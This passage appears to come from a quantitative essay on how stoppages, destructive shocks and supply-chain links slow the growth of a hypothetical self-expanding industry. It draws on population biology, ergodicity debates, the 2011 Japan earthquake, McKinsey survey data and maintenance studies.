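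Stoppages also cause drag, because some sites have better luck than others. The site that halts for a month after every 48 months of running, on average, loses 0.016 per year of long-run growth to stoppages. Only about 0.001 of this is drag, assuming that running and recovery times are both exponentially distributed. If every stoppage lasted exactly a month, drag would be about half as large. The expression A × a − d already gives the growth of a typical history, so subtracting drag from it counts the same loss twice.

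The comparison with volatility in finance is therefore only partly right. An investor usually takes the expected return as given and asks how much fluctuations around it reduce long-run growth, a reduction called drag. Disruptions almost always reduce output, so they lower the mean itself, and for most disruptions this accounts for nearly all the lost growth. Treating the 10% shocks as volatility and subtracting only half their variance would give a reduction in growth of 0.001 per year, about a twentieth of the true figure. For disruptions that destroy a tenth of the base or less, the mean loss is a good estimate and drag is a small correction. Drag exceeds the mean loss only when a single shock destroys more than about 80% of the base. An industry with many sites that fail independently will rarely lose so much at once, though shocks that strike many sites together can still make drag significant.

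### Lost doublings and lost time

A shock that destroys half of the industry's capital sets it back by one doubling, and a 10% loss sets it back by 0.15 of a doubling, however fast the industry grows. The time needed to regrow the capital therefore depends on the growth rate. In the reference case, where the industry doubles every year, it takes 55 days to recover from a 10% loss and a year to recover from a 50% loss. Those times would be 9 days and two months for an industry that doubled every two months, and 18 months and ten years for one that doubled every ten years.

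An industry that stands idle for a month falls about a month behind, plus the few days it takes to replace what wore out. Faster growth does not recover the lost month, and a faster-growing industry misses more doublings during it.

The table shows how much each of the two kinds of disruption lengthens the doubling time at three speeds. Depreciation is 0.10 per year throughout.

| Doubling time without disruptions | Half the capital lost every 10 years | One-month halt after every 48 months |
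|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Growth stops | 5.2% longer |
| 0.99 years | 11% longer | 2.4% longer |
| 2 months | 1.7% longer | 2.1% longer |

At a ten-year doubling time, losing half the capital every decade cancels all growth, while the halts slow it only a little. At a two-month doubling time, the halts slow growth slightly more than the destruction does. If an industrial explosion speeds up, destructive shocks of a given size and frequency will reduce its growth rate by a smaller and smaller percentage. Halts will keep reducing it by about the same percentage unless recovery speeds up too. Recovery might speed up, since a faster industry can also make spare parts faster, but some delays, such as waiting for a flood to recede, don't depend on how quickly factories work.

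### The danger to a small early base

The formulas so far assume that the base can regrow after any loss. But a new industry might have only a few sites, and it could lose all of them. If a fire destroys the one building that holds all its capital, δ is 1, the logarithmic loss is infinite, and nothing is left to regrow from.

In an extreme example from Sober, a population of 10 has an even chance each year of tripling or dying out. After three years its expected size is 33.75, but it has a 7 in 8 chance of having died out.

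When units succeed or fail independently, the risk of losing them all falls quickly as their number rises. *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity of Cell Phenotype* gives a formula for this risk in cells. If each cell has a chance *g* of dividing and a smaller chance *d* of dying in each period, a population that starts with N cells eventually dies out with probability (d/g)ᴺ. Suppose an industrial site can copy itself at the reference gross rate of 0.80 per year, and depreciation takes the form of a 10% yearly risk of losing the whole site. An industry that starts with one site then has a 1 in 8 chance of dying out. The chance is 1 in 64 with two sites and about 1 in 33,000 with five.

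Lande makes a similar distinction. Chance events that affect individuals separately average out in large populations, so they mainly endanger small ones. Catastrophes and bad years that affect everyone can endanger populations of any size.

Bad years that hit a whole population at once can drive it extinct even when its typical growth is positive. In one set of simulations in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025), populations started with 100 individuals, and in each generation the expected number of offspring per individual was either 0.76 or 1.16 across the whole population. The geometric mean was slightly above 1, which implies typical growth of 0.9% per generation, but about a quarter of the populations had died out by generation 100. Okabe and colleagues note that survival improves significantly if individuals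 disperse to places with different histories.

They also compared shrinking populations with the same geometric mean, 0.775, and found that those with more variable growth were more likely to survive beyond about 15 generations, because a few had long runs of luck. So the long-run growth rate alone does not determine the risk of ruin. An earlier paper, *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, gives the chance that a population is below a given threshold at a given time. This chance depends on both the mean and the variance of logarithmic growth.

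An industry growing at 0.70 per year is much safer than these populations. Suppose again that it loses half its capital once every ten years on average. The standard insurance formula for the chance that claims ever exhaust an insurer's reserves applies here, with capital in place of reserves. The chance that capital ever falls below its starting level is λ × −ln(1 − δ) / r, or about 10%. The chance that it ever falls below half that level is about 0.5%. Nearly all of the risk comes in the first year or two, before capital has doubled a few times.

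These figures matter if the industry needs some minimum size to work, for example one plant for each essential component. An industry that starts at exactly that minimum has a 10% chance of falling below it, and one that starts at twice the minimum has a 0.5% chance. Falling below the minimum would probably delay the industry's growth rather than end it. Unlike an extinct population, which has nobody to restart it, an early self-expanding industry could buy replacements from the ordinary economy around it.

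### The dispute over which average matters

Philosophers of biology have argued about how to average growth because they want to define fitness, meaning how well a type of organism is likely to reproduce. Takacs and Bourrat (2022), in *The arithmetic mean of what?*, compare two types. Type A alternates between five and six offspring per individual from one generation to the next, and type B alternates between two and ten. B has the higher arithmetic mean, 6.0 against 5.5, but the lower geometric mean, 4.47 against 5.48. If each type starts with one individual, after ten generations there are 24.3 million of A and 3.2 million of B.

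Takacs and Bourrat accept that the average number of offspring misleads here, but they argue that the arithmetic mean still works if one averages growth rates on a logarithmic scale. This agrees with using the geometric mean, because the average of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean. They prefer growth rates because these also suit organisms whose generations overlap.

Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, reply that this blurs the distinction between the logarithm of the average growth factor and the average of the logarithms, which differ when the environment varies at random. The average of the logarithms is never larger than the first quantity, and it determines which type prevails in a large population over a long time. They call it the long-run growth rate and note that it applies to overlapping generations too. They deny that any measure of fitness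 is right for every purpose, because others can predict better in small populations or over short periods.

Much of the disagreement was about wording. In *Context Matters*, Takacs and Bourrat (2024) say they meant growth that varies in a fixed pattern, and they accept using the long-run growth rate for random environments. They add that the logarithm of the average factor can still be the safest forecast for a single generation. In *What Is, and What Good Is, Fitness?*, Sarkar (2024) finds more agreement than disagreement between the two sides and notes that Takacs and Bourrat admit their original language was misleading.

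Factories of different ages work side by side, like overlapping generations, so the long-run growth rate is the right basis for an industry's doubling time. Autzen and Okasha's warning about short periods also applies, because an industrial explosion might last only a decade or so. If shocks that halve the base strike once a decade on average, 37% of decades have no shock, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. The average doubling time over the decade is 0.99 years with no shock, 1.10 with one, and 1.23 with two. The long-run value of 1.10 years is a reasonable central estimate, but any particular decade could easily differ from it.

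A harsher dispute in economics concerns which average people should try to maximise. Ergodicity economics is a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. A process is ergodic if its average over time equals its average across possible outcomes, and compounding growth is not ergodic. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) sets out the programme's model, in which people maximise the long-term growth of their own wealth. It describes a gamble that raises expected utility by 5% a round, while almost every gambler's utility eventually falls by about 5% a round. Ergodicity economists would caution against this gamble.

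Critics accept the arithmetic but dispute the advice to maximise long-run growth. Toda considers an investor who divides money between a risky asset and a safe one. To maximise long-run growth, the share of wealth in the risky asset should equal its extra expected return divided by the variance of its return. Standard economic theory also divides this share by the investor's risk aversion, a number for how much they dislike risk, so the two answers agree only when that number is 1. With an extra return of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%, maximising growth means borrowing to invest 125% of one's wealth, while an investor with a risk aversion of 3 would invest only 42%. Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience because it has produced few testable predictions, and says that its result for this problem goes back to work from the 1950s.

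*Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) also criticises Peters. The Erasmus School of Economics says in *Paper by Peter Wakker and Tong Wang published in prestigious journal* that they show his theory rests on elementary misunderstandings. The school employs two of the three critics, so it is not a neutral source.

The dispute matters when someone has to choose between risks, but it does not affect the formula for a typical history's doubling time, which only describes growth. Suppose a planner can build an industry that grows at 0.70 per year but loses half its capital once a decade on average, or a better-protected one that grows at a steady 0.64. The riskier industry's average outcome grows faster, at 0.65, but its typical history grows more slowly, at 0.631. After ten years, its expected size is about 11% larger than the safer industry's, yet it is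 ahead in only 37% of histories, those in which no shock has struck. The planner's choice therefore depends on whether they want the larger expected size or the better chance of being ahead.

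## Linked factories and shocks that strike many at once

The formulas so far describe a single site or many sites that fail independently. Real factories buy parts from one another and draw power from the same grid, and one earthquake can damage a whole region. The effect on growth depends on how the factories rely on each other. If a thousand sites all make the same things, the rest keep working when one stops, but shocks that strike many sites at once slow growth. If each site makes a part that all the others need, one stopped site can halt the industry, so shocks that strike many sites at once can do less harm than the same shocks arriving separately.

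### Sites that pool their output

Suppose N equal sites have the same average growth rate, and each site's growth fluctuates from year to year with standard deviation σ. After every short period of growth, the sites pool what they have and share it equally. In an industry, this could mean sending new machines to the sites that have fallen behind. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, analysed this arrangement to explain why living things share resources. (The mathematics here is standard, unlike Peters's disputed ergodicity economics.)

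Let ρ be the correlation between the fluctuations of any two sites. It is 0 if the sites are independent and 1 if they always have good and bad years together. Pooled growth is the average of the N sites' growth. Its variance contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) cross terms of ρσ², all divided by N², which simplifies to σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. Volatility drag is half the variance, so

drag = ½σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

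The table applies this to 100 sites with σ = 0.3 and average growth of 0.70 per year. The last column gives the number of independent sites that would have the same drag.

| Correlation between sites | Drag per year | Days added to doubling time | Equivalent independent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 12 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 25 | 1 |

Adding sites shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/N, which comes from shocks that hit each site independently. Shared shocks don't average out, so the drag never falls below that of 1/ρ independent sites. At a correlation of 0.5, going from a hundred sites to a million lowers the drag only from 0.0227 to 0.0225.

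A σ of 0.3 is high for ordinary stoppages. A site that halts for a month after every 48 months of running has a σ of about 0.05. If all such sites halted together instead of independently, the growth rate would fall by about 0.001 per year, which would add half a day to the doubling time.

Large destructive shocks make more difference. Suppose each of 100 sites loses half its capital once a decade on average. If the losses are independent and the sites pool their output, the industry loses 0.5% of its capital about ten times a year, grows at 0.650 per year and doubles in 1.07 years. If the same shock halves every site's capital at once, the industry behaves like the single base in the earlier example, and its doubling time is 12 days longer, at 1.10 years.

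### Why pooling raises growth

Pooling raises long-run growth without making any site more productive. Suppose each of two sites has an even chance each year of tripling or staying the same size. The average factor is 2, but a site on its own typically grows by a factor of √3, or 1.73. If both start a year at size 1 and only one triples, they end at sizes 3 and 1, which pooling evens out to 2 and 2. The total is still 4, but long-run growth depends on the product of the factors, and 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Two independent sites that pool every year typically grow by a factor of 1.86. If their good years always coincided, pooling would change nothing and the factor would stay at 1.73.

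When there are many sites, sharing capital between them takes a long time to make much difference. With σ = 0.3, a hundred independent sites would lose about 0.0007 per year to drag over their first decade without sharing, compared with 0.0005 if they shared continuously. The difference is small because their total is already an average over many histories. Sharing becomes important only when a few lucky sites hold most of the capital, which at these values would take roughly a century. For an industrial explosion lasting a decade or two, having many independent sites matters more than moving capital between them.

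Capital also needs to be spread fairly evenly. Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues (2019) modelled members who share only with their neighbours in a network in *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion*, and tested their formula on simulated networks of 10 and 100 members. Sharing always raised long-run growth, but by less when some members ended up much richer than others. In their formula, the sum of the squared shares of capital replaces 1/N. If one site held half of an industry's capital and 99 others split the rest equally, the industry would have about as much drag as one with four equal sites.

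Sharing with a slower-growing site can also leave the faster one worse off. In Peters and Adamou's model, if two independent sites both have a σ of 0.3, the faster one gains from pooling only if its average growth is less than 0.045 per year above its partner's. The model leaves out transport costs, which for heavy machinery could easily exceed the gain.

Ecologists have found a stronger effect in populations that move between habitats. Benaïm, Lobry and colleagues (2023), in *Untangling the role of temporal and spatial variations in persistence of populations*, considered two habitats that alternate between good and bad conditions, with one good whenever the other is bad. The bad periods slightly outweigh the good ones, so a population confined to either habitat dies out. If conditions change slowly and a few individuals migrate, the combined population can grow quickly, because the migrants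 multiply in whichever habitat is good. The migration rate needed for this falls exponentially as the periods get longer. Benaïm and colleagues also found the effect when conditions switched at random times.

This benefit disappears if the habitats have good and bad periods at the same time. Hening, Nguyen and Yin (2017), in *Stochastic population growth in spatially heterogeneous environments*, analysed two habitats with perfectly correlated fluctuations. In that case, more movement always lowered long-run growth, and linking two declining populations never saved them. Movement only takes individuals from the better habitat to the worse one. Similarly, an industry gains from redirecting new machines only if some sites are doing well while others are in trouble.

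### Stages that all need one another

A chain of production behaves very differently. To make robots, an industry needs steel, motors, chips, electricity and much else, and if any one of these is missing it makes no robots. Suppose there are 50 such stages, each available 99% of the time, with no stocks of parts to keep the others going during a stoppage. If the stages fail independently, the chance that all of them are working at a given moment is

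0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605

The industry runs only 61% of the time. In the reference case, its growth rate falls from 0.70 to 0.38 per year and its doubling time rises from 0.99 to 1.8 years.

This calculation lets a stage break down while it is idle and waiting for another stage. Engineers who study production lines usually assume that a machine can fail only while it is working, as Gershwin (2016), in *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, points out. MIT's *Manufacturing Systems Analysis Lectures 6-9* introduce a formula by Buzacott for a line of this kind with no stocks between machines. The reasoning behind it is simple. A stage with 99% availability needs one hour of repair for every 99 hours of work. While one stage is under repair, the others stand idle and can't fail, so repairs never overlap. Fifty stages therefore need 50/99 hours of repair for each hour of production, and

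availability = 1 / (1 + 50/99) = 0.66

The doubling time is then 1.6 years. The better assumption depends on the cause of the failure, because a bearing wears out only when it turns, but a flood can damage an idle plant as easily as a busy one.

The table shows availability, with doubling times in brackets, for chains of different lengths.

| Number of stages | Independent failures | Idle stages cannot fail | All stages fail together |
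|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% (1.11 years) | 91% (1.11 years) | 99% (1.00 years) |
| 50 | 61% (1.81 years) | 66% (1.61 years) | 99% (1.00 years) |
| 100 | 37% (3.59 years) | 50% (2.33 years) | 99% (1.00 years) |

In the last column, the length of the chain makes no difference. Each stage is down for 3.65 days a year. If all 50 stages stop on the same days, the industry loses only 3.65 days. If they stop independently, their outages overlap very little and the industry loses 144 days. Correlation therefore helps when stages depend on each other, although it hurts sites that work in parallel.

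Shared shocks help only if each stage's total downtime stays the same. In practice, a shared cause such as a blackout usually adds downtime on top of the stages' own breakdowns. If blackouts stopped everything for a further 1% of the time, the 50-stage chain would run 60% of the time instead of 61%.

### Chains with many plants at each stage

A large industry would have many plants at each stage, so a single breakdown would reduce a stage's output without stopping it. Suppose the plants at a stage are interchangeable and fail independently, there is no spare capacity, and the stage with the lowest output on any day limits the whole industry. With ten plants at each of the 50 stages, the industry produces 88% of its maximum output on average and doubles in 1.15 years. With a hundred plants at each stage, it produces 96% and doubles in 1.03 years.

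Most of the loss in the simple chain thus comes from having only one plant per stage. The loss returns even with several plants per stage if they tend to stop together, for example because they share a design fault, since the stage then behaves like a single plant. An industry would do best if plants that make the same thing failed independently and plants that make different things failed together.

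Subtracting 39% from the published growth estimates would count some lost time twice, because most of them already include ordinary downtime. The 61% figure illustrates the risk to a young industry with one plant for each essential component.

### How shocks spread between firms

Economists have used natural disasters to measure how closely real supply chains resemble the rigid chain in this calculation. The best-studied case is the March 2011 earthquake in north-east Japan. It caused a tsunami and the failure of the Fukushima nuclear plant, but the four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output.

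Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the effects using a credit-reporting agency's records of the suppliers and customers of about 750,000 firms. They counted the supply links between each firm and the disaster area. To avoid confusing lost supplies with direct damage, they left out firms with headquarters in the four prefectures. They then compared the sales growth of the remaining firms with that of firms in the same industry and prefecture that were at least five links away.

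| Relationship to firms in the disaster area | Fall in yearly sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers | 3.1 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

The earthquake's effect on sales growth was still visible four supply links away from the firms in the disaster area. Those firms' sales growth was 3.3 percentage points below that of firms elsewhere, and their direct customers did about as badly. Before the earthquake, growth did not differ significantly between the linked firms and the comparison group. When Carvalho and colleagues replaced the real supply links with random ones, the effect almost vanished.

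Using a model of the whole economy, they estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's GDP growth over the following year by 0.47 percentage points. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the figure would have been 0.21, so the links multiplied the loss by about 2.2. Japan's industrial production fell by 13.4% in April 2011, and its growth returned to its earlier rate within a year. In a rigid chain, where every product is essential and there are no stocks, output across the country would have stopped.

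If stoppages in a self-expanding industry spread to the same extent, one-month halts every four years would add about 20 days to the doubling time instead of nine. This estimate is rough, because a short halt at one plant probably spreads less than a regional disaster. But an industry already producing as fast as it can would have fewer idle plants to make up the lost output.

### Suppliers that are hard to replace

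In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) examined 41 smaller disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013, such as hurricanes, floods and blizzards. Each caused over $1 billion of damage and lasted less than 30 days. Listed American firms must name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales, so Barrot and Sauvagnat could match suppliers with about 2,000 customer firms. They excluded pairs within 300 miles of each other, so that one disaster was unlikely to strike both firms.

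When a disaster struck a supplier, the supplier's sales growth fell by 3 to 5 percentage points, and its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 points a year later. Since these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs, a proportional effect on customers would have been about a tenth of a percentage point. Customers' sales did not rebound later, so the loss appears to have been permanent. The effect appeared only while the two firms were trading, so a general fall in demand is unlikely to have caused it.

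The effect was larger when the customer could not easily find another supplier. Customers' sales growth fell by 5 points if the supplier made differentiated goods, but hardly at all if it made standard goods that trade on an exchange. Suppliers with high research spending or many patents also affected their customers more than other suppliers did, though the gap was narrower.

This links the two arrangements described earlier. A supplier of standard goods is one of many parallel sites, so others can replace it, whereas the only maker of a specialised part is a stage in a chain. When a disaster stopped a hard-to-replace supplier, the customer's other suppliers also lost sales even though the disaster hadn't hit them, presumably because a firm that lacks one part has less use for the rest.

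Each dollar of sales that suppliers lost led to a total of $2.40 in lost sales among their customers. This isn't directly comparable with the factor of 2.2 from Japan, because sales count the value of purchased parts again at each step, whereas GDP doesn't.

Putting the whole supply chain under one owner would probably not help. In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, Barrot and Sauvagnat say they would expect similar results within a single firm when a shock hits the division that makes a particular part. A robot maker that made all its own components would still stop production if its only gearbox plant burned down.

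### Shared power, places and software

Power shortages are the clearest example of a shared cause, because nearly every factory needs electricity constantly. The 2011 earthquake left Japan short of about 7.3 gigawatts of generating capacity. The power companies imposed rolling blackouts in March, and that summer the government ordered large users in the east to cut consumption by 15%.

Eastern Japan's grid runs at 50 hertz and western Japan's at 60, and the converters between them could carry only 1.2 gigawatts. This kept the west from sending much power east, but it also kept the shortage from spreading west, where energy production hardly changed. Carvalho and colleagues used this division as a further test and found that western firms with links to the disaster area also lost sales, so the power shortage can't explain the whole spread of the shock.

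Location can link suppliers in the same way. The Tokai region of central Japan is a hub of manufacturing supply chains, and a major earthquake is expected there. Carvalho and colleagues estimate a better than 50% chance over 30 years of an earthquake there that would lower GDP growth by 0.48 percentage points, and a better than 10% chance of a loss of up to 2.17 percentage points. A self-expanding industry might cluster its plants to shorten delivery times, but this would expose more of them to each disaster.

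Even a minor shared cause removes most of the benefit of having many sites. Suppose a tenth of each site's downtime comes from a shared cause and outages from all causes last equally long. The correlation between sites is then about 0.1, so thousands of sites have as much drag as ten independent ones. This matters if the shared cause can destroy capital, but it hardly matters for ordinary halts, because their drag is already tiny.

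Software would be a more important shared cause of disruption in an industry without human workers. Workers at different factories rarely all fall ill on the same day, but robots that run the same control program share its faults, and one bad update could stop every site. If a software fault halted the entire industry for three days every year, the doubling time in the reference case would rise by only about three and a half days. If each site instead halted for three days at a different time of year, the delay would be about the same for parallel sites and far longer for a chain of dependent stages.

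The greater danger is that a total halt might last longer than a partial one. Working sites can send spare parts and repair robots to one that has stopped, but a total halt also stops the sites that make the parts. A shared fault that takes months to repair could therefore do much more damage than the three-day example suggests.

### Shocks that come in clusters

Shocks can also cluster in time, as when aftershocks follow an earthquake or a war brings repeated attacks. If the base is all of one kind, clustering doesn't change its long-run growth rate, because the timing of losses doesn't affect its final size.

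Clustering makes outcomes less certain. Suppose each shock halves the base, and shocks arrive either singly, once a decade on average, or in pairs in quick succession, once every 20 years on average. The long-run growth rate is 0.631 per year in both cases. The table shows how often a decade contains each number of shocks.

| Shocks in a decade | Arriving singly | Arriving in pairs |
|---|---|---|
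| None | 37% | 61% |
| One | 37% | 0% |
| Two or three | 24% | 30% |
| Four or more | 2% | 9% |

Most decades are better when shocks come in pairs, but the bad ones are worse. Pairing leaves the chance that the base ever falls below its starting size at about 10%, but raises the chance that it ever falls below half that size from 0.5% to about 5%, a serious difference for a young industry.

When the base has several sectors that supply one another, clustering can also change the long-run growth rate. The biologist Shripad Tuljapurkar derived an approximation for populations made up of several interacting groups, such as young and adult animals. De Lara (2009), in *Environmental Noise Variability in Population Dynamics Matrix Models*, gives it as

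log λₛ ≈ log λ₁ − τ²/(2λ₁²) + θ/λ₁²

Here λₛ is the factor by which a typical history grows each period, and λ₁ is the factor if conditions stayed constant at their average. The term with τ² is the reduction in growth caused by variance. The term with θ reflects autocorrelation, the tendency of good or bad conditions to persist from one period to the next. This term can be positive or negative, and it is zero if there is only one group. The approximation holds for small fluctuations, and according to the review *Persistence for stochastic difference equations* (2011), it has yielded many useful insights into how populations persist.

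The timing of shocks matters when an industry has several sectors. Suppose an industry needs mines and factories in equal amounts. A shock that destroys half the mines halves output and leaves half the factories with nothing to process. If a second shock soon destroys half the factories, output falls no further, because those factories were surplus. If the second shock strikes the mines again, output falls to a quarter. If the second shock comes years later, after the industry has restored the balance, it halves output whichever sector it strikes. Clustering therefore does less harm if successive shocks strike different sectors, and more if they keep striking the same one.

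*Impacts of Tempo and Mode of Environmental Fluctuations on Population Growth* (Monmarché, Schreiber and Strickler, 2024) gives formulas for growth when conditions switch very quickly or very slowly. With very fast switching, growth approaches the rate that average conditions would produce. With very slow switching, it approaches the average of the rates each set of conditions would produce if it lasted forever. Between these extremes, growth can rise and then fall as switching speeds up. *Population size in stochastic multi-patch ecological models* (2025) notes that runs of similar conditions give a population a better chance to grow, because it has time to adapt.

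For an industry, the size of this effect depends on how long disruptions last. Suppose two regions with the reference values take turns running, with one halted while the other runs, and a tenth of each region's capital moves to the other each year. Each region runs half the time, so on its own it would grow at 0.30 per year. If the regions swap every year, their combined growth rate is still only 0.30. If they swap every ten years, it rises to 0.47 because capital has time to build up in the region that is running, and with very slow swaps it approaches 0.61. Halts that last weeks are far too short for this buildup, so bunching them together would leave the doubling time almost unchanged.

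## How often factories, chip plants and robots stop

Measurements of how much time real industry loses to stoppages differ by a factor of ten or more. Much of the difference arises because some measurements cover a single plant, others a firm and others a whole industry. Only the idle share of an entire industry's capacity can go directly into the growth equation.

### The McKinsey survey

The example of a one-month halt every four years resembles a finding in the McKinsey Global Institute's report *Risk, resilience, and rebalancing in global value chains* (2020). The institute asked 35 experts in carmaking, aerospace, electronics and pharmaceuticals how often disruptions of different lengths occur. The first two columns of the table give their average answers. The other columns convert these into lost days, assuming that every disruption stops all production.

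| Length of disruption | Average interval | Assumed length | Days lost a year if the bands are separate | Days lost a year if each band includes all longer disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 weeks | 2.0 years | 1.5 weeks | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 2–4 weeks | 2.8 years | 3 weeks | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 1–2 months | 3.7 years | 1.5 months | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| 2 months or more | 4.9 years | 3 months | 18.6 | 18.6 |
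| All | | | 44 (12% of the year) | 25 (7% of the year) |

Each entry in the fourth column is the length of the disruption divided by the interval. For example, 10.5 days every two years comes to 5.3 days a year. Adding the four bands gives 44 days a year, or 12% of the time.

The last column is there because the report is inconsistent about what the bands mean. Its chart gives 3.7 years as the interval between disruptions of one to two months, but its text gives the same interval for disruptions of "a month or longer". If the text is right, every band includes the longest disruptions, and adding the bands counts them four times. Disruptions of at least one week would happen 0.50 times a year and disruptions of at least two weeks 0.36 times, which leaves 0.14 a year lasting between one and two weeks. Counting each disruption only once would lower the total to 7%.

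The higher total is probably what the experts meant. Susan Lund, one of the lead researchers, spoke of a disruption of "a month to two months" every 3.7 years, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Shocks to Supply Chains Can Erase a Year's Profit, McKinsey Says* (2020). The other interpretation would also mean, oddly, that four in ten disruptions of a week or more last over two months.

Both totals depend heavily on the open-ended last band. The 12% would fall to 10% if disruptions in that band lasted exactly two months, and rise to 17% if they lasted 25 weeks. The longer figure is possible, since *Why investing in supply chain resilience pays off* (Lund and George, 2020) cites a study in which factories took 22 to 29 weeks to recover from the five most disruptive supply-chain events of 2018. But a factory that takes half a year to recover is usually producing something for much of that time.

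### Why 12% is a high reading

Many disruptions stop only part of a firm's production. In modelling the financial damage, McKinsey's researchers assumed that a shock puts half of a company's revenue at risk. If the average disruption halves output, the 12% becomes 6% and the 7% becomes about 3%. The researchers checked their model against a 40-day strike at General Motors in 2019, counting a third of revenue as at risk. That strike lost about as much output as a complete halt of 13 days.

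The same report's profit estimates also suggest that less than 12% of time is lost. Disruptions cost an average company an expected 42% of one year's profits per decade. Lund and George estimate that a single 100-day production shutdown costs 30 to 50% of a year's profits in most industries. An average decade of disruptions therefore costs about as much as one such shutdown, which takes up 2.7% of the decade. The true share of time lost is probably higher, because the model discounts losses in later years and includes sales from stock during short halts. Even so, it would take several such shutdowns per decade to reach 12%.

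It is also unclear whether the intervals apply to firms or to industries. According to the report, the experts described their industries' experience, but Lund applied the figures to "the average company". If experts counted a disruption whenever a tenth of their industry stopped, the industry as a whole would lose 1.2% of its time, not 12%.

The sample is small, and the experts answered from experience rather than outage records. They came from industries with long international supply chains. McKinsey advises companies on supply-chain risk, so it has some commercial interest in making the problem look serious, though nothing suggests this affected the answers.

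The choice of these four industries may not matter much, because they don't look much more or less exposed to disruption than the ones a self-expanding industry would need most. McKinsey's researchers ranked 23 industries by their exposure to pandemics, cyberattacks, earthquakes, heat, floods and trade disputes, with 1 as the most exposed. Among the four surveyed, electronics came 6th, aerospace 8th, carmaking 14th and pharmaceuticals 19th. Among those a self-expanding industry would need most, mining came 5th, semiconductors came 9th, and machinery, which makes up a large part of Binder's fastest-growing economy, came 18th.

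### Ordinary breakdowns

Factories lose time to breakdowns lasting minutes or hours, as well as to disruptions lasting weeks. Thomas and Weiss (2020), in *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance*, collected figures from about 70 American plants for the standards agency NIST. On average, managers estimated that 7.8% of planned production time was downtime and that unplanned repairs caused 31.7% of this downtime. Multiplying the two gives about 2.5% of planned time lost to breakdowns.

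| Employees at the plant | Downtime, share of planned time | Share of downtime from unplanned repairs | Planned time lost to unplanned repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 8.5% | 19.8% | 1.7% |
| 20–99 | 5.6% | 46.0% | 2.6% |
| 100 or more | 10.5% | 21.7% | 2.3% |
| All plants | 7.8% | 31.7% | 2.5% |

The 7.8% covers all downtime, although Thomas and Weiss sometimes call all of it unplanned. Respondents to the *Machinery Maintenance Survey* were asked for their total downtime and then for the part due to unplanned maintenance and repair. The rest presumably includes scheduled maintenance, tool changes and waiting for materials, which the questionnaire doesn't separate.

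An average of these plant-level figures can represent the whole industry if one plant's breakdown doesn't stop the others. The average should give more weight to plants that produce more. Plants with at least 100 employees account for 78% of the sales in these industries. Weighting the three size groups by sales raises total downtime from 7.8% to 9.5% and slightly lowers the loss from breakdowns, to 2.3%.

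The margin of error is wide. Thomas and Weiss estimate that breakdown downtime cost the country $18.1 billion in 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of $9.4 billion to $29.5 billion. A proportionally similar range around 2.5% would run from about 1.3% to 4%. Plants chose whether to respond to the survey, and the results exclude food, textiles, oil refining and chemicals.

Maintenance habits seem to make a large difference to downtime. In a later paper, *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, Thomas and Weiss divided 71 plants into two halves. Downtime averaged 10.4% of planned time in the half that relied more on fixing machines after they failed, and 4.9% in the half that did more maintenance in advance. Within that second half, downtime was 4.4% at plants that used sensor readings to predict failures and 5.3% at plants that followed a fixed schedule.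 Thomas and Weiss call these comparisons anecdotal because the groups are small. The plants may also differ in other ways, such as the age of their machines.

An older Swedish survey they cite found more downtime, 13.3% of planned production time. So 5 to 13% is a reasonable range for all downtime in today's plants, with breakdowns causing perhaps a third of it.

A plant that runs two shifts can service its machines at night without recording any downtime, because downtime is counted only during planned production time. An automated industry that worked around the clock would have to do the same servicing during production, so its downtime could be higher even if its machines were equally reliable. However, Binder's emergency growth rates already include ordinary downtime, so subtracting the 5 to 13% from them would count that downtime twice.

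Breakdowns also destroy some machinery. Thomas and Weiss estimate that replacing machines damaged beyond repair, and similar costs of failures, came to $16.3 billion in 2016, or about 0.3% of the $5.4 trillion of physical capital that Davidson and Hadshar give for all US manufacturing. The survey covers only part of manufacturing, so the share in those industries would be somewhat higher. It would still be small compared with a depreciation rate of 10% a year, which should already include these losses. Defective products waste a further 1.2% of output, but the managers attributed only about 2% of defects to maintenance problems.

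### How long single plants take to recover

Reports of individual outages are better evidence of how long recovery takes than of how often plants stop, because plants that keep running seldom make the news. The reports also show that the date of the first restart can be misleading.

On 19 March 2021, a fire stopped a production line at the Naka plant of Renesas, a Japanese company that makes chips for cars. The line restarted after 29 days and regained full capacity 97 days after the fire. If output rose steadily in between, the line lost the equivalent of 63 days of normal production, more than twice the 29 days it was fully stopped.

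A short power cut can stop a chip plant for weeks, as happened during the Texas freeze of February 2021. The worst of the electricity shortage lasted less than a week, but Samsung's chip plant in Austin took about six weeks to return to normal. Two nearby plants belonging to NXP, another chipmaker, were shut down for more than three weeks before they began to restart. A chip spends weeks or months going through hundreds of steps in very clean air, so a sudden loss of power can ruin unfinished chips and force engineers to clean and recalibrate the whole plant.

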